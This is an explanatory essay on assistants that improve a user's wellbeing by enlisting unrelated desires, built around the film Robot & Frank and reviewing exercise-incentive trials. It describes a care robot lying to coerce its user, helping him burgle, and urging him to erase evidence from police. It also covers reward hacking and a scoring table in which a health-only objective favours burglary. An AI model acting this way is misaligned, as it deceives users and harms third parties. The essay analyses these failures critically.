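# Assistants That Improve a User's Wellbeing by Encouraging Unrelated Things the User Wants

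## What is the case of the health robot and the burglar?

An assistant, such as a robot or a phone app, may have the job of making one person healthier. The obvious methods are diet, exercise, medicine and company. But people ignore a lot of good advice, and they will get up at five in the morning for something they love. An assistant that picks its methods by results alone may therefore do best by encouraging a project unrelated to health. Often this is just good coaching. Sometimes, though, the project is dangerous, illegal or harmful to someone else, and the assistant does its job well by a means that hardly anyone would have agreed to beforehand.

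The usual example comes from *Robot & Frank*, a 2012 American comedy-drama in which a care robot helps its patient plan burglaries because the planning is good for him. The robot has a *wellbeing objective*, a goal or reward that scores an assistant by how well its *user* fares, for example in health. The user is the person whose wellbeing the assistant should improve, who may not be the person who set the goal. In the film, a son sets it for his father. A *third party* is anyone else the assistant's strategy affects. The father's love of burglary is an *enlisted desire*, something the user already wants for other reasons and that the assistant uses to get healthier behaviour.

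### The plot

Frank Weld is a retired cat burglar who lives alone in a small town in the near future and is losing his memory. His son Hunter, who lives hours away and has a family of his own, is tired of visiting every week, so he brings Frank a robot. According to an essay on the film by the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, Frank must accept the robot or move to a "memory center". The robot's purpose, in a line from the film quoted in *Beyond Prosthetic Memory* (DeFalco, 2016), is to "monitor and improve" his physical and mental health. Frank makes it clear that he doesn't want the robot.

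In *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses*, Burton, Koenig and colleagues (2017) transcribed several conversations between Frank and the robot as a case for students to discuss. In the earliest, Frank is panting through the woods and complaining about hikes. The robot replies that its program's goal is to improve his health, adds "I'm able to adapt my methods", and offers him some other moderate exercise. Frank answers that he would rather die eating cheeseburgers than live on steamed cauliflower. The robot keeps the same goal but tries another method. Frank starts walking after it tells him that if he dies, it will have failed, and its owners will send it back to the warehouse and wipe its memory.

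Frank next goes to a knick-knack shop, where he pockets a small sculpture but slips it back onto the shelf when a shopkeeper challenges him. On the way home he finds it in his bag. The robot explains that it saw he had the sculpture and that he forgot it when the shopkeeper distracted him, so the robot took it for him. Frank, now rather interested, asks whether the robot knows what stealing is, and it defines stealing as taking property without permission or right. When he asks how it feels about having stolen something, it has no thoughts on the matter and offers dessert. Frank then asks whether any of its programming makes it obey the law. The robot offers to add state and federal law to its programming, and Frank quickly says, "Leave it as it is. You're starting to grow on me."

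The Hastings Center essay describes the robot as knowing what stealing is but not that it is wrong. Burton and colleagues leave open whether the robot is unaware of the social harm or ranks Frank's wellbeing above it. The difference matters because more information might correct the robot's ignorance, but a robot with the wrong ranking could know everything about theft and still help Frank steal.

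The robot also wants Frank to take up a long-term project and suggests gardening, but Frank prefers teaching it to pick locks. When the robot tells him he needs a hobby, he replies, "Teaching you how to pick locks is my hobby" (The Movie Buff, 2015). The two then steal an antique copy of *Don Quixote* from the local library to please the librarian, Jennifer, and later jewels from Jake, the rich young developer who is turning the library into a community center. According to Burton and colleagues, the robot's protocols call for a long-term activity that keeps Frank mentally engaged and physically active. Preparing a heist meets both criteria, so the robot allows it and helps.

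While they watch Jake's house from the woods, Frank brings up the memory wipe. The robot admits that it told him the story only to coerce him. It puts his health before its other directives, apparently including the duty to be truthful, and it does not care whether anyone erases its memory. Frank finds this more disturbing than the burglary.

Frank erases the robot's memory anyway. As the police close in, the robot urges him to wipe it because it holds the evidence that could send him to prison. Frank resists because he now regards the robot as a friend. *Recognition, collaboration and community* (Teo, 2020) describes how the robot persuades him by repeating his old patter about diamonds and jewels as proof that it is only "an advanced simulation". Frank ends up in a care home full of identical robots, where he slips his son a note hinting that the jewels are under the tomato plants in the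 garden.

Critics disagree about who leads whom. Burton and colleagues see the robot as central to steering Frank back into crime. In Teo's reading, Frank leads. Frank discovers that he can manipulate the robot, hijacks its abilities, and recognises his part in bending its directives to his ends only when it is time to wipe its memory. The scenes support both readings, since Frank wants to return to crime and the robot insists that he have an absorbing project. For the general problem, who suggested the burglary matters less than the fact that the suggestion rated well on the only measure the robot used.

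### What kind of evidence a film is

The film is a thought experiment, not evidence about machines, and its makers more or less intended it that way. The screenwriter, Christopher Ford, explains in Kim's *ReThink Interview* that the idea came from a radio piece about eldercare robots, and that he left the question of technology open so that people would argue about it outside the theater. Burglary does Frank good because Ford wrote it that way, so we can't infer from the film how often a real assistant would find such a strategy or whether the patient would get better. The film does show that some quite ordinary premises (a health goal, freedom over methods, a user with an unusual past) are compatible and can lead to an outcome Hunter never had in mind when he bought the robot.

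Koistinen (2016), in *The (care) robot in science fiction*, defends this use of fiction because she cares less about whether such stories are realistic than about the questions they raise. The question she draws from this film is who decides what care an old person needs. Teo (2020) warned that films like it show far more than the technology could deliver, but for conversation that warning soon became outdated. Christian wrote in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (2025) that large language models were starting to bring the old idea of the machine caregiver within reach. The problem also doesn't require a robot that can crack safes, since a program that only talks can encourage a hobby.

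### Four features that make it hard

Four facts about the case matter in different ways. Burglary in itself has nothing to do with health, Frank enjoys it, it seems to improve his health, and it harms other people.

Planning a burglary is good for Frank's health because it gets him to walk, watch, remember and practise. It has this effect only because he spent his working life as a burglar and was proud of being good at it. For most people with dementia, the same suggestion would be useless or frightening. A designer listing therapies would not have thought of it, so only an assistant free to look beyond such a list could find it.

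The strategy takes little effort because Frank enjoys burglary. Nagging him about hikes and cauliflower failed, but he works on locks without being nagged. DeFalco observes that his new vitality comes with passionate memories of a past when he was independent and agile. His enjoyment also makes it awkward to object on his behalf, though how far a man with dementia can consent to a felony is a separate question.

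The burglaries seem to help Frank, though the film doesn't prove that they do. The Society Pages' *Human robot care relations* (2020) points out that the robot confirms several times that Frank's condition has improved, and DeFalco also sees better cognition. But the robot is assessing the results of its own care. The burglaries also came with regular meals, daily walks and constant company, and The Society Pages mainly credits that care for the improvement. When Frank's daughter Madison moves in and switches the robot off, the household falls into disorder, as one would expect if ordinary care had produced most of the benefit. Frank's memory doesn't recover in any deep sense either, since he has forgotten that Jennifer, the librarian he is courting, is his ex-wife. A sceptic could accept every scene in the film and still attribute the improvement to a better diet and other ordinary care.

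The thefts also harm others. The library loses a rare book and Jake loses his jewels. Frank claims that no one gets hurt except "those insurance company crooks", a line the robot later quotes back to him. Hunter is harmed too, since Frank fakes a deathly illness to bring him home and uses him, without his knowledge, in a performance for the police. Frank himself risks prison, but he is the user, so a robot with a wellbeing objective has reason to weigh that risk. Cinema Clock's *Robot & Frank*, a listing-site synopsis with little authority, describes the robot as permitting thefts as long as risk and reward stay in balance. That presumably means the risk to Frank, and nobody in the story weighs Jake's losses.

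Suppose instead that a walking coach has a client who hates exercise and loves birds. The coach mentions that herons feed at dawn on a marsh two miles from the car park, and the client starts walking there regularly. Three of the four features are present, since herons have nothing to do with blood pressure, the client enjoys them, and the walking gets done. The fourth, harm to someone else, is missing. Most people would call this thoughtful, and it is hard to think of a principle that would condemn it without also condemning good teachers and physiotherapists. An objection to Frank's robot therefore needs to rest on more than its use of an unrelated pleasure.

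In intermediate cases, the desire that the assistant enlists is dangerous mainly to the user and to willing companions. Teo discusses one from the Disney film *Big Hero 6* (2014). Baymax, an inflatable healthcare robot, accepts increasingly dangerous missions from a grieving boy called Hiro on the grounds that they will improve his health and wellbeing. But Baymax refuses to kill the man responsible for the death of Hiro's brother, and Hiro gets round the refusal only by forcibly replacing its healthcare chip with one of his own. Frank doesn't need to tamper with his robot and only has to turn down the offer of an upgrade.

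### Duty, virtue and consequences

Burton and colleagues read the story through three traditions of ethics. In terms of duty, the robot seems at first to be a model servant because a single duty guides everything it does. But that duty overrides the duties to tell the truth and not to steal, so the robot's laws are local, whereas a moral law should hold for everyone. They find virtue ethics, which asks what sort of character someone should have, more useful. The robot pursues its proper end, the care of Frank, but lacks practical wisdom, the trained ability to judge what a particular situation requires. It protects his physical health in a way that directly harms his moral wellbeing, so they suggest that it has a limited understanding even of its own task. For consequences, they use the version of consequentialism that justifies a social rule by what happens when people generally follow it.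 Where people respect property, everyone spends less on locks and on replacing losses, and Frank and the robot show little concern for that long-run cost.

The remark about moral wellbeing is the most damaging of these criticisms because it does not depend on Jake. If it is right, the robot did its job badly, rather than doing its job and neglecting the rest of the world. It assumes, however, that honesty is part of how well a person fares, and the robot's brief covers only physical and mental health. Frank could also reply that he would prefer being a good thief one last time to being a well-behaved patient. Burton and colleagues themselves notice that the heists push him to new excellence in the skill he cares about most, and that when he does reconsider, he seems to be thinking about what sort of self and legacy he wants, not about having broken the law. His reply raises Koistinen's question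 again of whether a robot, or a son, may overrule him.

### Rewards, plans and goals

The film does not explain how its robot chooses what to do. The standard terms for describing such choices come from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science in which a system learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. The heron coach can serve as an example if we now imagine the coach as a program on the client's phone.

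The *agent* is whatever chooses, here the program. An *action* is something it can do, such as nagging the client to exercise or mentioning the herons. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, such as one point for every ten minutes the client walks that day. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "mention the herons on dry days and the shopping arcade on wet ones". As Christian describes it, the agent starts with a random policy and gradually learns one that maximizes the expected total of future rewards, often giving later rewards less weight than earlier ones.

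How far ahead it counts is its *horizon*, and this can reverse the choice. Suppose nagging produces a thirty-minute walk today, after which the client mutes the program for the rest of the week, while the herons produce twenty minutes a day for seven days. Leaving out any discount for delay, the totals are:

| Horizon | Nagging | Herons | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3 points | 2 points | Nagging |
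| 7 days | 3 points | 14 points | Herons |

The agent with the longer horizon counts more days than the other one, but it is no kinder. A burglary that takes weeks to prepare therefore appeals only to an agent that counts weeks of Frank's engagement.

Minutes walked are a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the real goal of health. Proxies are known to diverge from the goals they stand for. Christian describes how Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, trained an agent on a boat-racing game in 2016 and rewarded it for in-game points. It left the track and drove in circles round a harbour, collecting power-ups that kept reappearing. Similarly, the economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, and found that she was force-feeding him water.

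Frank's robot fails in a different way from the boat. The boat collected points without racing properly, but in the film's account Frank's health really does improve. Even a perfect measure of his health would have given the burglaries a high score, so better measurement alone would not have protected Jake.

Burglary is a *terminal goal* for Frank, something he wants for its own sake, though courtship and spite towards Jake are also among his motives. For the robot it is purely an *instrumental strategy*, chosen only because it serves the robot's objective, and the robot would have encouraged chess instead if chess had kept Frank as busy. The robot treats its memory as a means too, pretending to value it when that gets Frank walking and asking him to destroy it when that keeps him out of jail. The robot also differs from a machine that simply adopts its user's wants. Christian remarks that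 a system that infers a compulsive gambler's goals from his behaviour and adopts them becomes an enabler. Frank's robot would help a gambler gamble only for as long as it judged that the gambling was doing him good.

Finally, a *side effect* is a change that the strategy causes but the objective does not measure. If the phone program's client tramples a nest on the way to the herons, the points for that day stay the same. Jake's missing jewels are a side effect. If Burton and colleagues are right that the burglaries damaged Frank's character, that damage is one too, because the robot's instructions covered his health but not his honesty.

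## Does tying healthy behaviour to something a person enjoys work?

Behavioural scientists have tried milder versions of the film robot's method, mostly with audiobooks, games and small sums of money. People usually go to the gym or walk somewhat more, but much of the gain fades within weeks or months. Nearly all of these trials count visits or steps, which are proxies for health. Where researchers also took physical measurements, they mostly found no difference.

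### Audiobooks at the gym

*Temptation bundling* means allowing yourself something you want now only while you do something that benefits you later. Milkman, Minson and Volpp (2014) first tested the idea in *Holding the Hunger Games Hostage at the Gym*. In the autumn of 2011, they recruited 226 people at a large American university, 86% of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group picked four audio novels from a list of 82 page-turners and could hear them only on a borrowed iPod that stayed in a locker at the gym. Another group loaded the novels onto their own iPods and were advised to save them for workouts. The control group got a $25 bookshop voucher. The researchers counted how often each person swiped into the gym.

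Milkman and colleagues estimate that the locker group made 0.48 more visits per person in the first week than the control group, which averaged 0.94. That is 51% more, or about one extra visit per person every two weeks. Advice alone brought 29% more visits, a difference that chance could explain. The locker group's lead then shrank by about 0.07 visits a week, a rate that would erase it in seven weeks. In the two weeks after the gym's Thanksgiving closure, both audiobook groups went less often than the control group. Over all nine weeks, the locker group averaged 0.21 more visits a week than the control group, which is not reliably different from zero. Weight, waist, pulse and body fat did not differ between the groups. Visits were counted from entry records, so a few people may have listened to their novel at the gym without exercising, though Milkman and colleagues think this unlikely.

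People in the locker group who enjoyed their first workout more also gained more from the arrangement. At the end of the study, the researchers offered everyone a chance to win an iPod with a novel on it, and asked what they would pay to have the gym keep it locked up for a month. About 61% would pay something, and the average offer was $6.91. Unlike Frank, who started walking because the robot lied to him, these people knew how the arrangement worked and still wanted it.

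A later and much larger trial left people free to use their entertainment outside the gym. In *Teaching temptation bundling to boost exercise*, Kirgios, Mandel and colleagues (2020) studied members of 24 Hour Fitness, an American gym chain. They offered all 2,334 people in the main comparison a free audiobook, workout reminders and tiny cash rewards for four weeks. About half also saw a cartoon and a video explaining temptation bundling, and were invited to pledge to keep their favourite shows, books or podcasts for the gym. During the programme, this group was 2.2 percentage points more likely than the rest to go to the gym at least once in a given week, which could be chance, and made no more visits in total. Over the next ten weeks, the difference in the likelihood of a weekly visit was 3.2 points, which is less likely to be chance.

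The paper's headline figure is bigger, a 10–14% rise in the likelihood of a weekly workout, and the rise lasted up to seventeen weeks. It comes from a different comparison, between members who got both the audiobook and the explanation and members who got neither, 6,792 people in all. The researchers had not registered this comparison in advance, and they had to reweight the data because the odds of being assigned to each group changed during recruitment. Only 14% of the people who learned about bundling downloaded the book, so the book itself can hardly have had much effect. Kirgios and colleagues suspect that the gift worked as a hint. When they showed the offer to 75 other gym-goers, 80% guessed that the book was meant for workouts. Members may have taken the hint and bundled exercise with shows they already had, but it's impossible to tell from check-in records.

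This trial was one of twenty in a larger experiment, reported in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021), which compared 54 four-week programmes among 61,293 members of the chain. Weekly visits rose by 9% to 27% in 45% of the programmes, but only 8% of the programmes had an effect that was still measurable after the four weeks. The best-performing programme offered a very small reward for coming back after a missed workout and did not draw on members' passions.

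Collins (2022), in *Megastudy scepticism*, converts those percentages into gym visits. The control group averaged 1.48 visits a week, and the successful programmes added between 0.14 and 0.40. With only about a thousand people in each group, the data could not distinguish the top programme from more than half of the others, so the ranking means little. Everyone in the experiment had joined a gym and then signed up for a programme to build better habits, which makes them unlike people who have no wish to live more healthily.

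Practitioners, professors and lay people overestimated the megastudy's effects roughly tenfold when they tried to forecast them. They also failed to predict which programmes would work best, though Collins objects that each programme got too few forecasts to prove much. If people can't foresee which encouragement will work, an assistant that searches for whatever motivates its user probably has to try different kinds on the user to find out.

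A novel is just as enjoyable at home, so someone has to keep the audiobook at the gym for it to encourage exercise. Frank, however, has to leave home to scout a house, as the bird lover does to see the herons. When the thing a person wants already requires the healthy behaviour, nobody has to restrict access to it, and the effect might well be stronger or last longer, though the gym trials didn't test this.

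### Points, teams and rivals

Games come closer, because they try to make the exercise itself enjoyable. *Gamification* is the use of points, levels, teams and competition outside ordinary games. According to *BE ACTIVE* (2024), a summary from the American College of Cardiology, Alexander Fanaroff's team tested it on 1,062 people with heart disease or a high risk of it, whose median age was 67. Everyone got a step counter and chose a goal for walking more. The team then randomly assigned each person to get a game, small payments that they lost if they fell short, both, or neither (the control group). The table shows how many more daily steps each group added than the control group.

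| Group | During the year | In the six months afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 538 | 460 (not significant) |
| Money | 492 | 328 (not significant) |
| Game and money | 868 | 576 |

The best result, 868 steps, is a little under half a mile. The gain is modest, but it lasted a year, far longer than any gain in the gym trials, and about two-thirds of it remained after the game and the payments stopped.

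MLO's *Short-term incentives for exercise can lead to sustained increases in activity* (2024) reports a larger rise, of more than 1,500 steps a day after a year. That figure compares participants with how much they walked before, and it includes those who got only reminders. All of them had volunteered, put on a tracker and picked a goal, any of which might have led them to walk more. The smaller numbers in the table show what the game and the money added. MLO also mentions a 6% lower risk of premature death, but that figure is an estimate based on the extra activity and earlier studies, not a count of deaths in this one.

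Competition seems to help, though nobody has shown that it works better than support or collaboration. In *Effect of Behaviorally Designed Gamification With Social Incentives on Lifestyle Modification*, a 2021 trial with adults with poorly controlled diabetes, players who competed had gained 606 more daily steps than the control group after a year. Players with a supportive version of the game had gained 503 more than the control group, and those with a collaborative version 280 more, though the collaborative result could be due to chance. The margins of error for competition and support overlap almost entirely.

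Some games had no detectable effect. *Effect of Gamification With and Without Financial Incentives to Increase Physical Activity*, a 2021 trial with overweight American veterans, found no significant benefit from a game with social support alone. Adding money produced a benefit of about 1,200 steps a day, but this fell to 564 after the programme ended and was no longer statistically significant. In *Effects of Using a Smartphone App Combined With Behavior Change Techniques*, Simoes, Proença and colleagues (2026) gave 53 Brazilian adults either educational material, a step-counting app with personal messages, or the same app and messages with rankings, badges and challenges. After six weeks, 10 of 16 people with the app and messages alone were on an upward trend, compared with 7 of 15 who also had the game features. There is no sign that the game features helped, though the groups are too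 small to show that they did harm.

Mazéas, Chalabaev and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of a Digital Health Physical Activity Program Integrating Gamification for Obesity*, compared a games programme from the French company Kiplin with supervised exercise at a hospital, a harder test than comparing it with doing nothing. The 50 patients had obesity or type 2 diabetes. Over three months, the Kiplin patients, who played in teams and also had online exercise classes, gained 1,085 more steps a day than the hospital patients. Six months later, Mazéas and colleagues put the gap at 1,775 steps. That is hard to reconcile with their other results, in which the Kiplin patients were 834 steps above their starting point and the hospital patients had hardly changed. The 834-step figure is safer to rely on. By that later measurement, 25 of the 50 patients had dropped out. Kiplin is also among the affiliations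 listed on the paper.

Step counters may also have made the games look more effective than they were. They miss exercise on a stationary bike, and patients whose steps earn points have more reason to keep the tracker on. The hospital patients improved on a six-minute walking test and the Kiplin patients did not, although the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Results also varied between patients. When the researchers analysed the 21 Kiplin patients individually, seven had clearly improved, one had declined, and the rest showed no clear change.

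Pooled results are much the same. *Effectiveness of Mobile Health–Based Gamification Interventions for Improving Physical Activity*, a 2025 analysis of trials with heart patients, found an increase of 697 steps a day and a small effect that remained about two and a half months after the games ended. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Gamification on Physical Activity*, from 2022, found no significant effect at follow-up across all its trials, but a small one (0.15 of a standard deviation) in a sensitivity analysis. There is good evidence that games get people walking, but weaker evidence that they keep walking, and nobody can yet predict who will respond.

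### Pokémon GO

Unlike the games described so far, which were designed for health, Pokémon GO was designed for fun. In the game, released in July 2016, players catch cartoon creatures that appear on a map of their real surroundings and collect supplies at real landmarks called PokéStops. They have to move around to make progress, so for many of them exercise was a by-product of something they wanted to do anyway. It is the closest thing to Frank's burglaries that researchers have measured in a large population.

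In a 2016 BMJ study, Howe and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American iPhone owners aged 18 to 35, 560 of whom played the game, and asked them to report the daily step counts their phones had stored automatically. The researchers took the change in players' steps after they installed the game and subtracted the change among non-players over the same weeks, a method called difference in differences. In the first week, players walked 955 steps a day on top of their previous average of about 4,250. The gain then shrank and was gone by the sixth week.

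The method assumes that, without the game, players and non-players would have followed the same trend. Nobody assigned the game at random, so people may have installed it just when they felt like getting out more. Phones also count steps only while their owners are carrying them, and players had a new reason to carry theirs. Both problems would make the game look more effective than it was. On the other hand, an average can hide a minority who kept walking more for months.

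Faccio and McConnell studied the game's harms in *Death by Pokémon GO*, using police accident reports from Tippecanoe County, Indiana, from before and after its release. Crashes rose more near PokéStops, where drivers could collect supplies in passing, than in places farther away. As a check, they looked at the game's "gyms", battle sites that drivers could not use on the move, and found no similar rise. They estimated the cost to the county, including two deaths, at $5.2 million to $25.5 million over 148 days.

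Police reports do not usually record what was on a driver's phone, so the link to the game is inferred from where and when the crashes happened. The comparison with gyms makes this inference fairly strong, since a general rise in traffic around landmarks should have increased crashes near gyms too. The nationwide estimate of $2.0 billion to $7.3 billion is much less reliable because it is extrapolated from a single county with a large university, where young players were presumably common.

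The two studies can't be combined to show whether the game was good for people overall, because they cover different populations and nobody has converted six weeks of extra walking into dollars. But the crashes are a side effect, like Jake's missing jewels, so a score based on steps would include the 955 steps and leave out the crashes. The game also rewarded people for reaching a PokéStop whether or not they walked there.

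### Can a reward spoil the pleasure?

Rewarding people for doing something can also weaken their own wish to do it, which psychologists call the *undermining effect*. In a 1973 experiment, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett chose nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens and promised some of them a certificate for drawing. A week or two later, with no certificate on offer, those children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had not expected one. One explanation is that children who draw for a certificate come to see drawing as a way to get a reward.

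Deci, Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 experiments in 1999. People who had received an expected, tangible reward for an activity chose it less often in a later free period. The drop was 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations, depending on what they had to do to earn the reward. Praise had the opposite effect, at least among students. Cameron and Pierce had pooled 96 experiments in 1994 and found no general harm from rewards, and the two groups argued for years. Deci's group objected that the earlier analysis had mixed interesting tasks with dull ones, so gains on the dull tasks hid losses on the interesting ones.

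When Cameron, Banko and Pierce separated interesting tasks from dull ones in 2001, they did find the drop in later interest for interesting tasks, provided that the reward was tangible, expected and only loosely tied to how well people did. For dull tasks, rewards increased later interest. The two sides therefore disagree less about the data than the tone of their dispute suggests. It is still unclear how much the effect matters outside the laboratory, where the free-choice period lasts years rather than a few minutes.

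For most people exercise is closer to the dull task, and the trial results are consistent with that. Milkman and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which researchers paid people to visit a gym eight times. After the payments ended, the people who had been paid still went more often than others, by 0.26 visits a week in one experiment and 0.59 in the other. In BE ACTIVE, the people who had received money did not drop below the control group once the payments stopped. The audiobook groups did drop below the control group after Thanksgiving, but Milkman and colleagues think the novels had become less tempting during the break, and the groups were small enough that chance may have contributed.

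Rewards pose a greater danger to the desire an assistant draws on than to the exercise. The bird lover goes to the marsh because she loves herons. If her phone starts awarding points for each heron, it attaches an expected, tangible reward to something she already enjoys, and both camps find that such rewards do harm. An assistant would do better to mention the herons without offering points.

### What automated coaches can choose

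In all these trials, people designed the encouragement beforehand. Researchers already use software that chooses when to encourage someone, and the best-studied example is HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests short walks or breaks from sitting. Klasnja and colleagues tested an early version in 2019 on 44 adults for six weeks. Five times a day, the app randomly either sent a suggestion or did not, so the researchers could compare the same person's steps with and without one. Walking suggestions increased steps over the next half hour by an average of 59, or 24%. The gain was 271 steps at the start of the study and shrank over the following weeks. Suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect.

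People get tired of prompts, so a later version, which Liao and colleagues described in 2020, learns when not to send them. At each of the five moments, a reinforcement-learning algorithm uses the user's circumstances, such as location, recent activity and the weather, to estimate how many steps a suggestion would add in the next half hour. It also keeps a running score called *dosage*, which rises with every prompt and decays slowly in between. The algorithm estimates from past data how much a higher dosage will reduce later steps, and weighs that loss against the steps the prompt would add.

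Suppose a suggestion would add 60 steps now, but the annoyance it causes would reduce walking by 80 steps over the following days. The app would usually not send it, though it would still sometimes send one by chance so that it keeps learning. The dosage term makes the app account for effects beyond the next half hour, but only effects on steps, so annoyance counts only to the extent that it makes the user walk less.

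HeartSteps cannot invent new suggestions. Its algorithm only decides whether to send one from a stock that the researchers wrote in advance. The other programmes' content was just as fixed. For example, Kiplin's patients played three set games and could not choose among them.

Coaches built on large language models tie exercise to enjoyment more loosely. In 2025 Jörke and colleagues presented Bloom, an exercise app with a chatbot coach that discusses a user's motives and obstacles and helps plan the week. They randomly assigned 54 people to use either Bloom or a version without the language model for four weeks. Both groups became more active, and the proportion meeting the recommended weekly amount of exercise doubled, but the researchers found no significant difference in activity between the groups. Chatbot users did report more enjoyment, more self-compassion and a stronger belief that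 exercise was good for them. The study was too short to show whether enjoyment would eventually lead to more exercise, and too small to rule out a modest effect on activity.

Bloom's coach writes its own sentences, so if a user brings up herons, it can build a plan around them. Its job is still to plan physical activity, and its makers tested it for unsafe advice before the trial. They steer it with written instructions and do not train it on how much its users walk. HeartSteps learns from its users' steps, but it can only choose when to send a ready-made suggestion. None of the coaches in these trials could both propose nearly anything and judge its methods by results, as Frank's robot does.

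## Why does a wellbeing objective leave almost any means open?

An assistant that is free to choose its methods and judges them by results can end up recommending a burglary without being malicious or badly built. It is enough that wellbeing has many causes and can always be improved further, that the objective covers only the user, and that people drop plans they don't enjoy.

### Many causes and no finishing line

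Nearly everything a person does affects their sleep, mood, memory and fitness, so a great many actions could count as ways of improving their health. An objective that scores only the result doesn't favor any of these actions over another that works equally well. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call such an objective *consequentialist*, and in their model two routes to the same outcome earn the same reward. They contrast it with a *deontological* objective, which scores the actions themselves, for example by how closely they match what a human professional did.

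A care robot that learned only by copying nurses would probably never plan a heist, but it would also never find anything that nurses hadn't tried. Marklund and colleagues say the main attraction of scoring outcomes is that a designer can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. Frank's son is in a similar position because he doesn't know what would get his father moving.

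Most writing on instrumental strategies deals with ones that would help almost any agent. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) summarises the standard account, in which certain intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals. Staying switched on is the usual example. Burglary, by contrast, is useful for one goal and one man, so a designer is much less likely to have prepared for it.

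The task also has no end. An assistant that has to book a doctor's appointment is done when it has booked one, but an assistant that has to improve someone's health can arrange good meals and a daily walk and still score higher by finding something better. A designer could set a target instead, such as 6,000 steps a day, but an assistant that isn't certain its user will keep meeting the target can always look for ways to make that more likely.

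### What the objective leaves out costs nothing

When an assistant compares plans, it gives no weight to anything its objective omits, however valuable that thing is. If the objective includes only the user's wellbeing, and stealing a rare library book would do the user slightly more good than borrowing it, then stealing is the better plan under that objective.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) classes this kind of harm as accidental. Such harm doesn't require a malfunction, because a system can carry out its task effectively and still cause what its designers wanted to avoid. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare it to the harm people do to animals when they cut down a rainforest. The loggers don't intend to harm the animals, which are much better off than if someone set out to torture them. Jake, the developer whose jewels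 Frank steals, is in the animals' position, since the robot isn't trying to harm him.

The same paper proposes judging whether such an assistant has done harm overall by comparing what happens with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it, taking into account everything the designer cares about. By this standard, Frank's robot could make things worse even while every health reading improves, if Hunter, who set its goal, objects strongly enough to theft.

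### Four plans for a retired burglar

In this invented example, a retired burglar is out of shape, and an assistant has to choose one activity for him. For each activity, it estimates how many points of health he would gain if he kept it up and how likely he is to do so. For simplicity, we assume he gains nothing from an activity he drops. The expected gain is then the full benefit multiplied by the chance that he keeps it up.

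| Plan | Full benefit | Chance he sticks to it | Expected health gain | Harms others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 10 | 0.3 | 3.0 | No |
| Walking group | 12 | 0.4 | 4.8 | No |
| Lock-picking club | 10 | 0.7 | 7.0 | No |
| Real burglary | 10 | 0.9 | 9.0 | Yes |

An assistant that scores only health ignores the last column and picks the burglary. The walking group would do him the most good if he went, but he probably wouldn't, and it would match the burglary's score only if his chance of sticking to it rose to 75%. Gardening, the club and the burglary are equally healthy, so their scores differ only because he wants to do some of them more than others.

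Choosing the lock-picking club instead would leave him 2.0 points worse off. Most people would consider that a small sacrifice to avoid robbing someone. But an assistant that gives no weight to the victim's loss has no reason to give up even a tenth of a point.

The table treats the risk of arrest as negligible. A health objective does count that risk, because prison is bad for the prisoner. Suppose that going to prison would take 30 points off the score and that the chance of it is 10%. The burglary's score then falls to 6.0, which is lower than the club's. The assistant can now do well either by recommending the club or by helping him avoid getting caught. Once the chance of prison drops below about one in fifteen, the burglary scores higher than the club again. The robot in the film behaves consistently with this when it urges Frank to erase the evidence in its memory.

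In a real case, the estimated chances of sticking to a plan would be the least reliable numbers. The experts who forecast the effects of the gym programmes were wrong by a factor of about ten. An assistant that chooses the highest-scoring of hundreds of plans will also tend to choose one it has overrated, so the victim might lose his jewels for a health gain that never happens.

### Would a better theory of wellbeing help?

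Health is only part of wellbeing. In everyday use the word tends to refer to health, but philosophers use it to mean how well a person's life is going for that person (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Well-Being*). They disagree about what that consists of. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, divides the answers into three kinds, and the choice among the four plans depends partly on which kind of answer the designer adopts.

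According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. By that standard, the burglary is probably still the best choice, since the old thief enjoys it most. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their intensity and duration, and neither depends on who owns the jewels.

But hedonism also allows staging a fake burglary with glass jewels and a paid "victim", a plan that isn't in the table. If he never finds out, he enjoys it just as much and nobody loses anything. Many people feel he would still be missing something. Robert Nozick made a similar point with his experience machine, which gives its user any experience he likes while he is really just plugged in. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake because we want to do things, not only to feel as if we were doing them.

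On a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that he actually gets what he wants. The thief wants to pull off a real burglary, so the staged one doesn't satisfy his desire, even if he never learns the truth. This supports the objection to deceiving him, but it is bad for Jake, because only a real burglary would give the thief what he wants.

Parfit imagines someone who knows all the alternatives and would most prefer to spend his life causing other people as much pain as he can without being detected. The Success Theory, Parfit's name for the version of the theory that counts all of a person's desires about his own life, implies that this life is the best one for him. Parfit treats this as a possible reason to reject the theory. An assistant whose objective was based on it would have a reason to help him live that life.

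How the desires are added up also matters. Suppose, Parfit writes, that someone injects you with a drug that gives you an extremely strong desire for another dose every morning. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and you will never run short. If wellbeing is the sum of all satisfied desires, the addiction makes your life better, because every day it adds a strong desire that is then satisfied. An assistant that used this sum as its score could do very well by giving its user new cravings that are easy to satisfy, and adding more would always raise the score.

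Parfit prefers a *global* version, which counts only what people want for their lives as a whole or for large parts of them. The addiction then counts as bad, since you would rather not be an addict. For the burglar, the answer depends on what he wants most from his life. If he wants to have been a decent father, the club or the walking group may be better for him, but if he wants to finish as the best thief in the county, robbing Jake is better for him. An assistant could hardly work out which he wants from a step counter, so it would have to ask him.

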